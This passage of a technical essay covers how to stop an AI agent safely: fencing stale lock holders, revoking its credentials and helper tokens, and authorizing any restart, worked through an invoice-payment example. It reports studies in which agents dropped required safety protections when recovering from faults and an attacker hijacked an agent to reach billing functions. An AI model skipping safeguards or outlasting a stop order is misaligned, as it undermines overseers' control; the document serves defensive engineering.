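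Kleppmann's premise was that a lock for correctness must stay safe whatever the timing. Programs can pause for any length of time, packets can arrive arbitrarily late, and clocks can jump. He gave two cases in which Redlock would let two programs hold the lock at once:

- One program gets the lock from servers A, B and C. The clock on C jumps forward, so C ends the lock early. A second program then gets it from C, D and E.
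- A program requests the lock and pauses before reading the replies. The lock expires on all five servers and a second program acquires it. The first program wakes up, reads the old replies and concludes that it holds the lock.

He also objected that Redlock doesn't issue fencing tokens, which are numbers that increase each time a lock is granted, so a resource can't refuse late writes from an earlier holder. He recommended combining these tokens with a system such as ZooKeeper, in which several servers agree on each step without relying on clocks, when correctness depends on the lock. He considered a single Redis server good enough when the lock is only for efficiency.

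Sanfilippo replied the next day, in a post signed antirez (2016). He argued that Redlock relies on a weaker premise, that computers can count off a few seconds with an error of perhaps 10%, even if their clocks disagree. He said administrators can prevent clock jumps by not changing clocks by hand and by spreading automatic corrections over time. But he accepted that Redis should switch to a clock that never moves backwards or jumps.

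On the second case, Sanfilippo pointed out that a Redlock client checks the time again after collecting the replies, so the program that woke up would discard its expired lock. Kleppmann conceded that he had overlooked this check, but answered that a program can still pause after it and that a write can still reach the resource late. Sanfilippo agreed, but said that every lock with an expiry time has this weakness, so it is not an argument against Redlock in particular.

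Their disagreement about fencing tokens matters more for a stopped agent. Sanfilippo asked why anyone would need a strong lock if the resource can already reject conflicting writes. He added that a random token is enough if the new holder first writes it into the resource and later saves its changes only if the token is still there. When a reader suggested a similar method, Kleppmann did not object, and said that a lock may then be unnecessary for managing writes to storage. The method also closes the gap described above, since the new holder marks the record before reading it. Sanfilippo also objected that many resources can't check a token, because the lock protects a physical object or a call to an outside service.

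He is right about that. The bank, for example, has no record of token 33 and would carry out a payment from any former leaseholder. An effect gate can do part of the checking by comparing tokens before it releases a request. Kleppmann's advice is better for the supplier's record, which the company's own database can protect. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a page on Sanfilippo's website, reports that both sides agree that fencing gives stronger guarantees where the resource supports it. The unsettled question is whether timing assumptions that almost always hold are good enough. Those assumptions are less reliable than usual after a stop order, because a shutdown kills processes, pauses programs and leaves messages half-delivered.

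### Chubby, Kubernetes and database sessions

Google had used the same idea ten years earlier in Chubby, its lock service for other Google systems. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a sequencer, a short text that contains the lock's name, whether the holder has exclusive use, and a number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. The holder sends the sequencer with its requests, and the receiving server rejects a request whose sequencer is out of date. Chubby's locks are advisory, so a program that ignores a lock can still write to the locked file. Google made them advisory partly because many locks protect resources in other services, which it would have had to modify extensively to enforce the locks, and partly so that administrators could reach a locked file without shutting down the program that held the lock.

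For servers that can't check sequencers, Chubby has a cruder protection called lock-delay. When a holder releases a lock normally, others can take it immediately. If the holder fails or becomes unreachable, Chubby withholds the lock for a period of up to one minute that the holder chose in advance. Burrows calls this imperfect. If the invoice company's database couldn't compare tokens, an extra minute would keep the colleague out until 10:01:40, so the late update at 10:00:52 would arrive while nobody else was using the record. An update that arrived after 10:01:40 would still be accepted.

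Kubernetes stores leases as objects that record the holder, the length of the term and the time of the last renewal. Components that need a single active copy use them to choose a leader. According to the Kubernetes election code, *leaderelection.go* (2015), the default term is 15 seconds. The leader tries to renew every 2 seconds and gives up after 10 seconds without success, which leaves 5 seconds before anyone else can take over. A candidate ignores the times written in the object and waits a full term, by its own clock, from when it last saw the object change. The clocks may therefore show different times, but one must not run more than about 1.5 times as fast as another, the ratio of 15 to 10.

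The Kubernetes leader election code comes with a warning that it doesn't guarantee a single active leader. According to the documentation of OKD, a Kubernetes distribution, the Lease object includes a count of how often the lease has changed hands, but this count is unreliable as a fencing token for two reasons. If an agent restarts under the same name, the code treats it as the existing holder and leaves the count unchanged, so the old and new processes have the same number. If somebody deletes the object, the count restarts from zero. Each run therefore needs its own name, and nobody should delete the object to free a stuck lease.

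An optional Kubernetes setting releases the lease as soon as a program cancels its work. According to Kubernetes, developers should finish everything the lease protects before they cancel, or two processes may act at once. This condition is hard for an agent to meet, because tools kept acting after a cancellation in Khan's tests. Kubernetes' *Leases* lists early release for one of the system's own core components as an experimental feature in version 1.36, off by default.

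Database locks usually belong to a connection or a transaction. When the agent's process ends, the operating system closes its connection, and the database rolls back the unfinished transaction and releases the locks. A write inside that transaction needs no fencing token, because it can't take effect after the rollback. A lock can outlive the agent in two common cases. If the agent's machine loses power or its network, nothing closes the connection, and with the usual Linux settings the database may take about two hours to detect the lost connection. If the harness borrowed the connection from a shared pool, the pool keeps it open after the agent exits, along with any lock that belongs to the connection. In either case, the controller has to find the session in the database and end it there.

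### Open orders on an exchange

Financial exchanges have had to decide what to do with a trader's open orders when the trader's software loses its connection. These orders are dangerous because others can still accept them but the trader can't withdraw them. Many exchanges offer a rule called cancel-on-disconnect, which cancels open orders when the connection drops.

Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* describes a rule that works much like a lease. A trading firm's software sends regular signals, and if Cboe receives nothing for two intervals, it cancels the firm's open orders. The shortest interval is 5 seconds, so Cboe can cancel orders after 10 seconds without a signal. Cboe advises firms to base the interval on how reliable their connection is. Choosing the length of a lease involves the same trade-off.

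Exchanges differ on which orders they cancel when a connection drops. CME Group, which runs large futures markets, applies the rule by default to new connections, but its *Cancel on Disconnect* excludes orders meant to stay open until a certain date or until cancelled. Cboe lets firms include them. Deribit's *Cancel On Disconnect* lets the trader choose by marking an order or a whole session in advance. Under TMX's *Cancel on Disconnect*, the exchange also blocks new orders on the affected connection, so the list of orders to cancel can't grow, but it promises only to try to cancel the open ones.

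The exchange can also cut the connection. CME Group may close a trader's ports if the trader's software behaves disruptively, but this doesn't by itself withdraw the software's claims. CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)* warns that open orders stay active unless the trader has cancel-on-disconnect. Without it, the trader must cancel them by other means, such as a separate kill switch.

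Cancelling a trader's orders after a disconnection may remove one that protected against a loss just when the trader needs it most. It also can't undo an order that someone accepted before the disconnection, because that order has already become a trade. For agents, it is therefore useful to decide beforehand which kinds of claim end when the agent goes silent. An agent's reservation of a test machine can end immediately, but a hold on a disputed invoice should remain, just as long-lived orders at CME Group survive a disconnection.

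### A safe release

The controller can free a stopped agent's claim in five steps, under its own identity:

1. Stop the renewals. The controller should tell the lease service to refuse them, because a request to the harness may not reach every thread. In the example, Kubernetes let the process live until 10:00:30. If the harness renewed every 30 seconds, it would have renewed again at 10:00:10 and kept the colleague out until 10:01:10. The refusal has to cover the helper agent's leases as well.
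2. Check that the resource is in a valid state. A supplier's record should not combine a new bank name with an old account number, and a deployment should not have reached only half the machines.
3. Fence. The controller raises the lowest token the database accepts to 34 before anyone else reads the record. If the record has changed since the check, it repeats the check.
4. Release the lease only if the stopped run still holds it with token 33. The comparison and the release must be a single operation. An unconditional release that arrived at 10:00:42 would take the lease away from the colleague.
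5. Record the former holder, the token, the state of the resource, and the time and reason for the release. If the database later refuses a late write, the controller adds this to the effect record, because the agent may have received a confirmation from the queue and treated the write as done.

The check comes before the fence because the agent may have made one of two related changes while the other is still pending, and fencing it then would leave the record half-changed. In an emergency, or if an attacker may control the agent, the controller should fence first and repair the record afterwards.

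The controller can let the lease expire instead of releasing it in step 4. In the example, the process ended at 10:00:30 and the lease expired at 10:00:40, so an early release would save the colleague at most 10 seconds, which is hardly worth the risk of a mistake. The controller does have to explicitly release a lock that never expires or a lease that lasts several hours.

### When to keep a claim

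Sometimes the controller should keep others from using a resource after the agent has stopped. It should do this by placing a hold, a lasting database entry with a reason, a responsible person and a review date. It should not renew the agent's lease instead, because that protection would end if the controller crashed.

| Situation after the stop | What to do with the claim |
|---|---|
| The record is valid and the database refuses old tokens | Release it |
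| A write is half finished | Hold the record until someone completes or reverses the change |
| The resource can't check tokens | Wait for an additional period, as Chubby does |
| A device is in an unknown position | Hold it until a person has inspected it |
| An external side effect is unresolved | Hold whatever could cause the effect again |
| Someone may have manipulated the agent | Quarantine the record, so that investigators can read it and nobody can change it |
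| The database has an in-doubt transaction | Leave its locks alone until the transaction has an outcome |

A hold should be as narrow as possible, because blocking the whole supplier would also stop payments that have nothing to do with the agent. A broader hold is justified when the agent may have falsified a record, because every later payment depends on that record.

### The supplier's record and invoice 18

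| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The lease service starts refusing renewals, and the controller puts invoice 18 on hold |
| 10:00:30 | Kubernetes ends the agent's process |
| 10:00:32 | The controller finds the supplier's record complete |
| 10:00:34 | The controller sets 34 as the lowest token the database accepts |
| 10:00:40 | The agent's lease ends |
| 10:00:41 | The colleague obtains a lease with token 34 |
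| 10:00:45 | The colleague saves the corrected account number |
| 10:00:52 | The database refuses the agent's late update with token 33 |
| 10:02:30 | A "no such payment" from the bank becomes reliable |

From 10:00:41, the colleague can work on the supplier's record without risk from the agent's earlier writes, but still must not pay invoice 18. Token 34 allows the colleague to write to the record, so the database would let the colleague order the payment. However, the token provides no evidence about what the bank did with the agent's request, and the lease ends almost two minutes before a negative answer from the bank becomes final.

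A colleague who pays through the bank's website bypasses the effect gate, so the hold should be placed on the invoice, in the register that everyone consults before paying. It should end when the effect record shows that the payment was confirmed, or that it failed and a person has decided to try again. A hold that expired after an hour would fail if the bank took longer than that to answer. The head of accounts payable is responsible for the hold, so that it doesn't become another lock that nobody releases.

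The corrected bank details also limit how the company can settle invoice 18. To repeat the payment with its original key, the company must send the original request, including the old account number. If that account was wrong, repeating the payment could send 12,400 euros to the wrong account, so the controller should only query the bank. If the first payment turns out to have failed, the company can pay the new account with a new key.

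## Revoking temporary credentials

When the colleague saves the corrected account number at 10:00:45, the stopped agent's access token still has more than six minutes left. The effect gate and the fencing token block the agent's payments and late writes, but any program with a copy of the access token can still read every supplier's bank details and write to any system the company forgot to put behind the gate.

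OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A token that another service already holds may stay valid after the task ends, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way.

### What an agent can hold

An agent that works in several systems may hold several kinds of credential:

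| Credential | What it does | When it ends by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Goes with each request and carries the holder's permissions | At expiry, usually after minutes or hours |
| Refresh token | Gets new access tokens from the identity service | After days or months, sometimes never |
| Cloud role session | Temporary keys that let a program act in a cloud role | On AWS, after 15 minutes to 12 hours |
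| API key | Identifies a program to one service, much like a password | Usually never |
| Certificate | Lets a program prove its identity with a private key | At its expiry date |
| Open connection | Carries many requests after a single login | When either side closes it |

Disabling an agent's account normally prevents new logins and new tokens, but tokens already issued often keep working because the systems that receive them don't check the account. For example, GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation for an agent gateway, says an operator can suspend an agent temporarily or revoke it permanently with a "kill switch". In both cases, the agent's existing tokens remain valid until they expire.

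Agents that run for weeks have more time to accumulate leftover credentials. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a cached credential can give access long after the user meant it to lapse. They surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found more research on collecting and retrieving that state than on governing it or giving it up.

### Two ways to check a token

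A self-contained token is a short text signed by the identity service. It lists the holder, the system it is meant for, the permissions and the expiry time. The receiving system checks the signature with the identity service's public key, confirms that the token is meant for it, and compares the expiry time with its own clock. These checks are fast and work even when the identity service is down. But revoking the token does not change its text, so it still passes all three checks.

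Alternatively, the receiver can check the token with the identity service that issued it. RFC 7662, a standard for the authorization protocol OAuth, defines this check as introspection. The receiver sends the token, and the service returns a reply with an "active" field set to true or false. The receiver may store the reply to reduce traffic, but not beyond the token's expiry. A revoked token can keep working at that receiver for as long as the stored reply lasts. If the identity service doesn't answer, it is safer to refuse the request, as with Control Room.

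A company can combine the two methods by sending its receivers a deny list of revoked token identifiers. The list stays short because the company can delete each entry once its token expires. Replacing the signing key is much cruder because it invalidates every token signed with the old key, including those of other agents and employees. Each receiver also continues to accept those tokens until it discards its stored copy of the old public key.

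Receivers can store permissions as well as tokens. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give the example of a customer-support agent that gets broad access when it starts and then relies on stored authorization decisions. An attacker who has taken over the agent's scheduling component uses those decisions to reach account functions that should need a fresh check each time, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend a central service that decides on every request. Revocation is most effective with such a service because no request can rely on an old decision.

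### Revocation standards and cloud mechanisms

RFC 7009 is the OAuth standard for revoking tokens. A program sends the token to a dedicated address at the identity service, which invalidates it. Services that follow the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. If a service can revoke both, revoking a refresh token should also end the access tokens from the same grant. Revoking an access token may leave the refresh token valid, so it makes sense to revoke the refresh token first.

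Under the standard, a program may revoke only tokens that the service issued to it, so a shutdown controller needs an administrator's interface to revoke the agent's tokens. The service also reports success when it receives a token it doesn't recognize, so a mistyped token gets the same reply as a revoked one. The standard requires immediate invalidation but accepts that the revocation may reach some servers later than others, and it sets no maximum delay. A receiver that checks only signatures will still accept a revoked token.

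If an agent works in other companies' systems, those companies need to know about the revocation. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one organization sends signed security events to another. A companion standard, CAEP, defines the events. Its "session revoked" event identifies the affected user, device or session. The receiver can have events delivered or collect them. Neither standard guarantees how quickly events arrive, and the receiver decides how to respond. A company that hasn't subscribed, or can't match the event to one of its own sessions, will leave the session open.

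Microsoft's continuous access evaluation applies the same idea between its identity service, Entra ID, and services such as Exchange Online and SharePoint Online. If an administrator disables a user's account or revokes its refresh tokens, Entra notifies these services, which then reject even unexpired access tokens and send the program back to Entra, where it is denied a new one. Microsoft says this can take up to 15 minutes. Because access can be revoked this way, tokens for programs that support the method can last up to 28 hours instead of about one. Coverage is narrower for software that signs in under its own identity, as many agents do. Microsoft documents it for requests to Microsoft Graph, its common interface to these services, and excludes managed identities, which Azure administers on a program's behalf.

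AWS takes a different approach to role sessions. It can't recall the temporary keys, but it checks the role's current permissions at every request. An administrator can therefore attach a policy that denies all requests made with keys issued before a time *t*₀:

deny if *t*_issued < *t*₀

The AWS console sets *t*₀ about 30 seconds into the future because the policy takes time to spread. Sessions issued after *t*₀ work normally, so somebody also has to remove the agent's right to start new ones. If the agent used its first role to assume a second, the second session has its own issue time and needs its own policy. The policy also blocks every other program that uses the role, which is a good reason to give each agent its own role. Revoking the agent's sessions doesn't stop servers it has already launched.

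HashiCorp Vault, a secrets store, can create a database account on request and attach a lease to it. When the controller revokes the lease, Vault deletes the account. Revoking the agent's Vault token also revokes that token's leases and any child tokens, except those created as "orphans". This is the best of these mechanisms for an agent with helpers, because one operation can revoke everything derived from a token.

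Vault normally queues revocations and retries them if the database is unreachable, so an account may still exist after Vault accepts the command to revoke it. An emergency option removes the lease from Vault's records even if deleting the account fails, which can leave a working account that Vault no longer tracks. In MySQL, a session that is already open keeps working after its user is dropped, until the session closes. If Vault only stores an outside supplier's API key, it can't invalidate the key, because deleting the stored copy doesn't stop the supplier from accepting it.

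### How long access can last

For a single token, the time it can still work after a stop has an upper bound:

*E* ≤ min(*L*, *D*) + *C*

*L* is the token's remaining lifetime when the stop order arrives. *D* is the time from the stop order until the revocation takes effect at its source, and *C* is the longest time a receiver relies on a stored answer. If the receiver also enforces the expiry time, as RFC 7662 requires for stored answers, the bound tightens to min(*L*, *D* + *C*). Some receivers accept tokens for a few minutes after expiry to allow for clock differences, so *L* must include those minutes.

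With 7 minutes left on the invoice agent's token, the bound gives:

| How the receiver learns of the revocation | Longest exposure | Calls at most |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't, because it checks only signature and expiry | 7 minutes | 105 |
| An event arrives after 15 minutes | 7 minutes | 105 |
| A policy takes effect after 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 8 |
| It asks the identity service, which revokes within 5 seconds, and stores answers for 60 | 65 seconds | 17 |
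| It asks the same service before every call | 5 seconds | 2 |

In the second row, the event arrives eight minutes after the token expires, so it has no effect on this token, though it would matter for one that lasts a day. For an API key without an expiry date, *L* is infinite and the exposure lasts until somebody deletes the key.

*D* also includes the time people need to notice the problem and find the right control. The number of calls is only a rough guide to the harm, since one call could copy the entire supplier list.

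### Okta's kill switch for agents

Okta sells identity services to companies, including a product for registering and controlling agents. In a support article from June 2026, Okta explains that the product's kill switch is a manual procedure. An administrator has to disable three components:

- the agent's record
- the linked application
- the associated authorization server, which issues the tokens.

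The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Suspicious behavior doesn't trigger the procedure. Okta tells customers who need a faster response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff.

Okta claimed much more in its product announcement, saying it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" of an agent that strays from its task. The support article is the better basis for a shutdown plan because it lists what an administrator has to do.

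Disabling a shared authorization server to stop one agent could cut off every other agent that uses the tools behind it. Okta has let customers put several tool servers behind one authorization server since October, according to Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of product announcements.

The agent's own key also survives deactivation. Okta's developer page *AI agents* states that an inactive agent can't authenticate, while Okta's list of status types states that deactivation doesn't affect the agent's credentials. Both can be true if the key stays attached to the agent's record and works again when somebody reactivates the agent. A company that suspects the key was stolen should therefore replace it before reactivating the agent. Okta's *Update AI agents* states that an administrator can't deactivate an agent's only active credential, so the new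 key must be active before the old one is deactivated.

In September, SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance* reported that Okta planned to add a kill switch that would revoke active tokens and end sessions when an administrator deactivates an agent. The switch is not in the production release notes for 12 November from Okta (2026) or in Okta's list of early-access features as of late November. Releasebot lists session revocation among the November features, but only for agents that serve a company's customers, and the invoice agent works inside the company. The wider switch may have shipped without being listed. A customer can check by deactivating a test agent and trying its old token, and until then should plan for the behavior described in June.

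### Tokens for helpers, shared keys and copies

RFC 8693 describes how an agent can obtain a token for a helper. The agent sends its own token to the identity service and requests another with different permissions or for a different system. The new token can identify both the helper and the person or agent it works for. If the helper delegates further, nested entries can record the whole chain of delegation.

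Exchanging one token for another is a single event and creates no lasting link between them. RFC 8693 leaves it to each implementation whether revoking the first token also revokes the second. The second token can expire later than the first, unless the identity service prevents it.

OpenAI recommends starting from a task token, bound to the agent and to whoever ordered the work, and exchanging it for narrower, short-lived credentials. If the identity service records the task's identifier with every token in the chain, the controller can find all of them with one search. Without that record, the controller has to trace each exchange through the logs, and if an entry is missing, it can't find the tokens that came from that exchange.

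The agent could also share its own token with the helper. One revocation would then stop both, but the helper would have all of the agent's permissions, and nobody could tell from the logs which of them made a call. Shared API keys are worse, because deleting one stops every program that uses it, while keeping it leaves the stopped agent with access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want each agent to have its own keys, and want systems to reject any key that isn't in a central registry. They would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges and require every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

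Credentials that the agent created are harder to find. An agent with sufficient rights could have made an API key for a script or a cloud user with a permanent key. Revoking the agent's own token doesn't disable them, because the service that issued them treats them as independent credentials. The controller has to search the audit logs for accounts, keys and access rights created under the identities of the agent and its helpers.

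Copies of a token can be anywhere the agent could write, including log files, messages and old checkpoints. Revoking the original makes all copies useless at receivers that learn of the revocation. Binding tokens to a certificate helps at other receivers, because a thief who has the token but not the certificate's private key can't use it. Okta offers this as an early-access feature. The agent has the private key, so binding a token doesn't replace revoking it.

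### The revocation procedure

Finding the credentials is often the slowest part. Robert Saul leads the AWS team that helps customers during security incidents. His slides for a talk, *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025), report that AI systems create service accounts, keys, tokens and trust between agents that are missing from responders' inventories. Responders then can't tell what a stolen credential opens, how to revoke it or which part of the business would stop working if they revoked it. Saul recommends a continuously updated list that gives each credential an owner and a business purpose, and a tested plan for revoking it. The slides contain no figures, but the advice fits the exposure bound because every minute of searching adds to *D*.

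With such a list, the controller can proceed in five steps:

1. List the credentials of the agent and its helpers, including any they created. The list should name each system that accepts them and how that system checks them.
2. Stop issuing. The identity service refuses new tokens, renewals and exchanges for the agent and its helpers, and the cloud provider refuses new role sessions. The controller then repeats the search, because one of them may have obtained a token during step 1.
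3. Revoke the parent and derived tokens. Refresh tokens and task tokens come first because they can produce others. The controller then revokes the access tokens individually, unless the identity service is known to revoke them with their parent.
4. Close sessions. The controller ends database connections, browser logins and remote command lines at the receiving system, since many systems check the credential only at login.
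5. Test that access fails. The controller presents the revoked token to each receiver with a harmless read request. It also requests a new token in the agent's name, which the identity service should refuse.

The controller has to test the revoked token directly on the services that receive it, because a database may still be using a cached answer after the identity service reports the token as inactive. A timeout or a missing page doesn't show that a service rejected the token. If a service still accepts it, the controller waits for the cached answers to expire and tests again. Any use of the token outside these tests suggests that somebody else has a copy.

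OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest authority affected, so that useful work can continue. That suits a fault in a single tool, but if an attacker may control the agent, the controller should assume that all the agent's credentials have leaked. Saul warns that hasty containment can do more damage than the attacker, for example when killing an agent corrupts data that other systems use. Responders therefore also have to decide whether to revoke credentials before or after the clean-up.

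### Short lifetimes or active revocation

A short token lifetime limits the exposure even if nobody notices the problem and no receiver supports revocation, but it increases traffic and dependence on the identity service. A group of 1,000 agents needs about one renewal per second with 15-minute tokens and about 17 per second with 1-minute tokens. With 1-minute tokens, an outage of the identity service also stops all the agents within a minute. However, the invoice agent could make at most 15 calls on a 1-minute token it already held, compared with 225 on a fresh 15-minute token.

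A short credential lifetime does little to cut off an agent that can keep renewing the credential. If the controller does not stop issuing tokens, a restarted harness gets another one.

Active revocation can be much faster than waiting for expiry, and it is the only protection against credentials that don't expire. But it works only if every receiver acts on it, and a receiver that ignores revocations goes unnoticed until somebody tests it. The bound contains the smaller of *L* and *D*, so each method still sets a limit if the other fails. Companies should use both, and give the shortest lifetimes to credentials for systems that check only signatures.

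Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, published in May 2026, also combines expiry with revocation. It advises organizations to replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and to revoke elevated rights as soon as a sub-task no longer needs them. A self-contained token can't expire on completion by itself, because its expiry time is fixed before anyone knows how long the job will take. The issuer has to estimate the duration or revoke the token at the end. For high-impact actions, the agencies advise issuing credentials only when they are needed. The invoice agent could then hold a 15-minute token for reading records and get a separate one for each payment.

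OpenAI likewise recommends short-lived credentials limited to one task and one system. It adds that a credential broker can stop issuing tokens, but responders still have to deal with those already issued. Neither document gives a maximum lifetime or revocation delay, so each company has to set its own based on the harm a few more minutes of access could do. The six agencies go further and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out an agent that can pay 12,400 euros.

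### The invoice agent's token and the helper's

Without revocation, the agent's token works until 10:07:00. The helper got its token by exchange at 09:59:50, when the agent asked it to check a supplier's bank details. If the identity service gives every new token 15 minutes, regardless of when the original expires, the helper's token works until 10:14:50, almost eight minutes longer than the agent's. If the controller revoked only the agent's token, the helper could make up to 223 calls at the same pace after the stop order.

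At 10:00:00 the controller signals the identity service to stop issuing tokens to either agent, and by 10:00:05 the service has revoked both existing tokens. How soon they stop working depends on the system that receives them. The supplier database checks tokens with the identity service but caches each result for up to 60 seconds, so it may accept a revoked token for that long. The company's document archive checks only signatures and expiry times, so a revoked token works there until it expires.

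| System | Agent's token works until | Helper's token works until |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier database | 10:01:05 at the latest | 10:01:05 at the latest |
| Document archive | 10:07:00 | 10:14:50 |

At 10:01:10 the controller tests both tokens. The database refuses them, but the archive still returns an old invoice. If the archive supports a deny list, the controller adds both token identifiers and tests again. Otherwise it can block the two agents' machines from reaching the archive, though a copied token would still work from another machine until 10:14:50. If there is any sign that someone has copied a token, the company should take the archive offline until then.

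## Authorizing a resumption

Revoking the invoice agent's tokens doesn't prevent other software from starting the agent again, which would undo the stop order.

### Software that restarts a stopped agent

Three common arrangements can bring an agent back:

- A process manager starts a program again when it ends. Linux's systemd, for example, has a setting that restarts a program only after a failure. It leaves the program alone if an administrator stops it through systemd, but a SIGKILL sent directly to the process looks like a failure. Kubernetes usually keeps a fixed number of copies running, so it replaces a copy that an operator removes. The replacement can start while the old copy is still in its grace period.
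- A retry queue gives a job to a worker and waits for confirmation that the worker has finished it. A stopped agent never confirms, so after a set time the queue gives the job to another worker.
- A scheduler starts the agent at fixed times, such as 02:00 every night, whatever happened to the previous run.

An operator could switch all of these off, but would first have to find them. The next software update might also restore the old settings.

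### The held state

A better protection is a held state, which is a durable entry stored outside the agent recording that the agent must not run. The controller writes this entry when it closes the effect gate, before it ends the process. The entry lists the agent, the task, the reason for the stop, and the person or monitor that ordered it. It also has a version number that increases with each new stop order.

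The launcher, the program that starts the harness, reads this entry before it loads a checkpoint or calls a model. If the agent is held, the launcher exits and reports that nobody should retry. It does the same if it can't read the entry. Because one of the launchers may lack this check, the identity service and the effect gate should check the entry too. A held agent that starts anyway gets no tokens and can't make payments.

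The hold has to cover the agent and its task, not just the stopped run. A scheduler gives each run a new identifier, so a gate that cancels runs by identifier, like SoundGate, would treat the new run as unrelated to the stopped one.

| State | What may happen | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Running | The agent works | A stop order changes it to held |
| Held | People and the controller investigate, and nobody may start the agent | An entitled person authorizes a resumption or closes the task |
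| Authorized | One start from one named checkpoint | The start uses up the authorization, or it expires, or a new stop order cancels it |
| Closed | Nothing further on this task | It doesn't |

One person may order an agent to stop because a supplier complained, and another because a monitor detected unusual traffic. Maintenance workers handle a similar problem by each putting their own padlock on a machine's main switch. The held entry should likewise list every stop order, and the agent should stay held until somebody has dealt with each one.

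An ordinary approval pause doesn't need a held state. Neither does a crash, if software can settle the unresolved effects.

### The rule for emergency stops on machines

In machine safety, the international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, requires the stop command to stay in force until somebody resets the button by hand. The reset only permits a restart, and somebody has to give a separate command to start the machine. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive has the same rule, and so does the 2023 regulation that replaces it.

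The rule exists because the person who releases the button may not be able to see the whole machine, and someone's hand may still be inside it. The directive also requires a deliberate action to restart a machine after any other stop, but allows automatic machines to restart by themselves if this creates no hazard. That exception resembles the one for an agent that has only crashed.

These rules don't apply to software that pays invoices, but they make a good model. The authorization corresponds to the reset and changes the agent's state from held to authorized. Nothing runs until an operator gives a start command, and the launcher then checks whether the conditions of the authorization are still met.

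The comparison is limited because an operator can often walk around a machine and look, while an agent's effects are spread across the bank, the suppliers and the company's own databases. The person who authorizes a resumption therefore depends on a good report.

### What an authorization contains

The person who authorizes a resumption should be responsible for the agent's work and able to refuse without anyone's permission. For the invoice agent, this is the head of accounts payable. If an attacker may have influenced the agent, a security officer should also have to approve, because the head of accounts payable can't judge whether the attacker still has access. Whoever repaired the agent shouldn't be the only one to approve the resumption. The agent, its helpers and other models may collect facts for the decision but shouldn't make it.

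Before deciding, the approver needs four pieces of information:

- The cause of the stop, and what has changed so that it won't recur. If nobody knows the cause, the report should state that.
- The chosen checkpoint, why it is trustworthy and which later work it lacks.
- The unresolved effects, with the answers from each receiver so far.
- Changes in the world since the checkpoint. Somebody may have paid an invoice by hand, corrected an account number or ended a contract.

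A general "yes, continue" would leave too much open. The authorization should bind the following:

| Element | What it binds | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | One checkpoint, identified by number and checksum | A start from an older or altered state |
| Software | The versions of the model, the harness and the tools | A start with a version that nobody assessed |
| Scope | Named tasks, tools and amounts | Work that the approver never considered |
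| Expiry | A deadline for the start and an end for the powers | A start next week on this week's facts |
| Single use | One start | A second copy, or a repeat after another stop |
| Hold version | The stop orders that the approver knew about | A start that ignores a newer stop order |

An agent can sometimes resume work while an effect is still unresolved. If the bank needs two days to trace a payment, the company could let the agent process other suppliers' invoices while a person keeps the disputed invoice on hold. The authorization must then explicitly exclude that invoice.

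### Permissions that a restore can't bring back

The software that runs an agent can prevent authority resurrection, in which restoring a checkpoint brings back an old permission. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes one such system, which separates what an agent can request from what it is allowed to do. Restoring a checkpoint in this system can change which tools are visible to the model, but gives the model no new authority over existing resources.

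When Agent libOS starts a new branch from a checkpoint, it calculates the permissions as an intersection, which can be written as

*P*_new = *P*_checkpoint ∩ *P*_current ∩ *P*_task

*P*_checkpoint is the set of permissions in the saved state, *P*_current is the set that is valid now, and *P*_task is any limit set for the task. Suppose checkpoint 42 lists the rights to read supplier records, change them and order payments. If the company has since withdrawn the right to change records, and the task limit allows only reading records and ordering payments, the restored agent can do only those two things. The right to change records doesn't return, because a revocation overrides the saved state.

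Agent libOS also doesn't treat a log entry as a permission. An entry can show that somebody once approved a payment, but the agent can't use it to make another. A person's approval can't replace a missing permission, since both are necessary. After a restart, Agent libOS keeps unresolved effects marked as unknown and doesn't blindly resend the requests.

In Zhang's main test, all 33 tasks succeeded safely, and 119 checks found no unauthorized effects and no wrongly refused ones. Zhang also recorded 42 runs with a real model. Twelve covered the standard workflows, and all of them completed the task safely. The other 30 compared two ways of presenting tools to the model, and 13 of 15 runs were fully correct in each group. Zhang says these results describe the tested configuration and are not rates to expect elsewhere. Agent libOS doesn't undo external effects, and an administrator with access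 to its database could alter its records. The tests support the design, but they are small and come from its only author.

### Plans made before the stop

An agent's saved plan can also be out of date. It may rely on a service that has since failed or an approval that has expired, and the agent will then look for another way to finish. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep the required protections when they do this. In one example, an agent had to scan a file before uploading it, but the scanning service failed.

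Agents dropped a protection in 41 of 249 runs where a protective service was made to fail, and in 9 of 247 runs with faults at random points. They still completed the task in 39 of these 50 cases, so checking only whether the task was finished would have missed most of these failures. Agents also skipped a protection in a third of the runs without any fault. In a further experiment, agents in 68 runs planned unprotected actions even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the evidence was missing.

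ARGUS, the system that Ma and colleagues built in response, checks a recovery plan several times:

1. It tries out the plan on an isolated copy of the current state and rejects it if any step lacks a required protection.
2. It gives an acceptable plan an identifier that works once and is tied to the rules and the state at that moment.
3. When the agent submits the plan, ARGUS uses up the identifier, even if the plan then fails. It compares the current state with the recorded one and rejects the plan if anything relevant has changed.
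4. It checks the conditions again immediately before each action.

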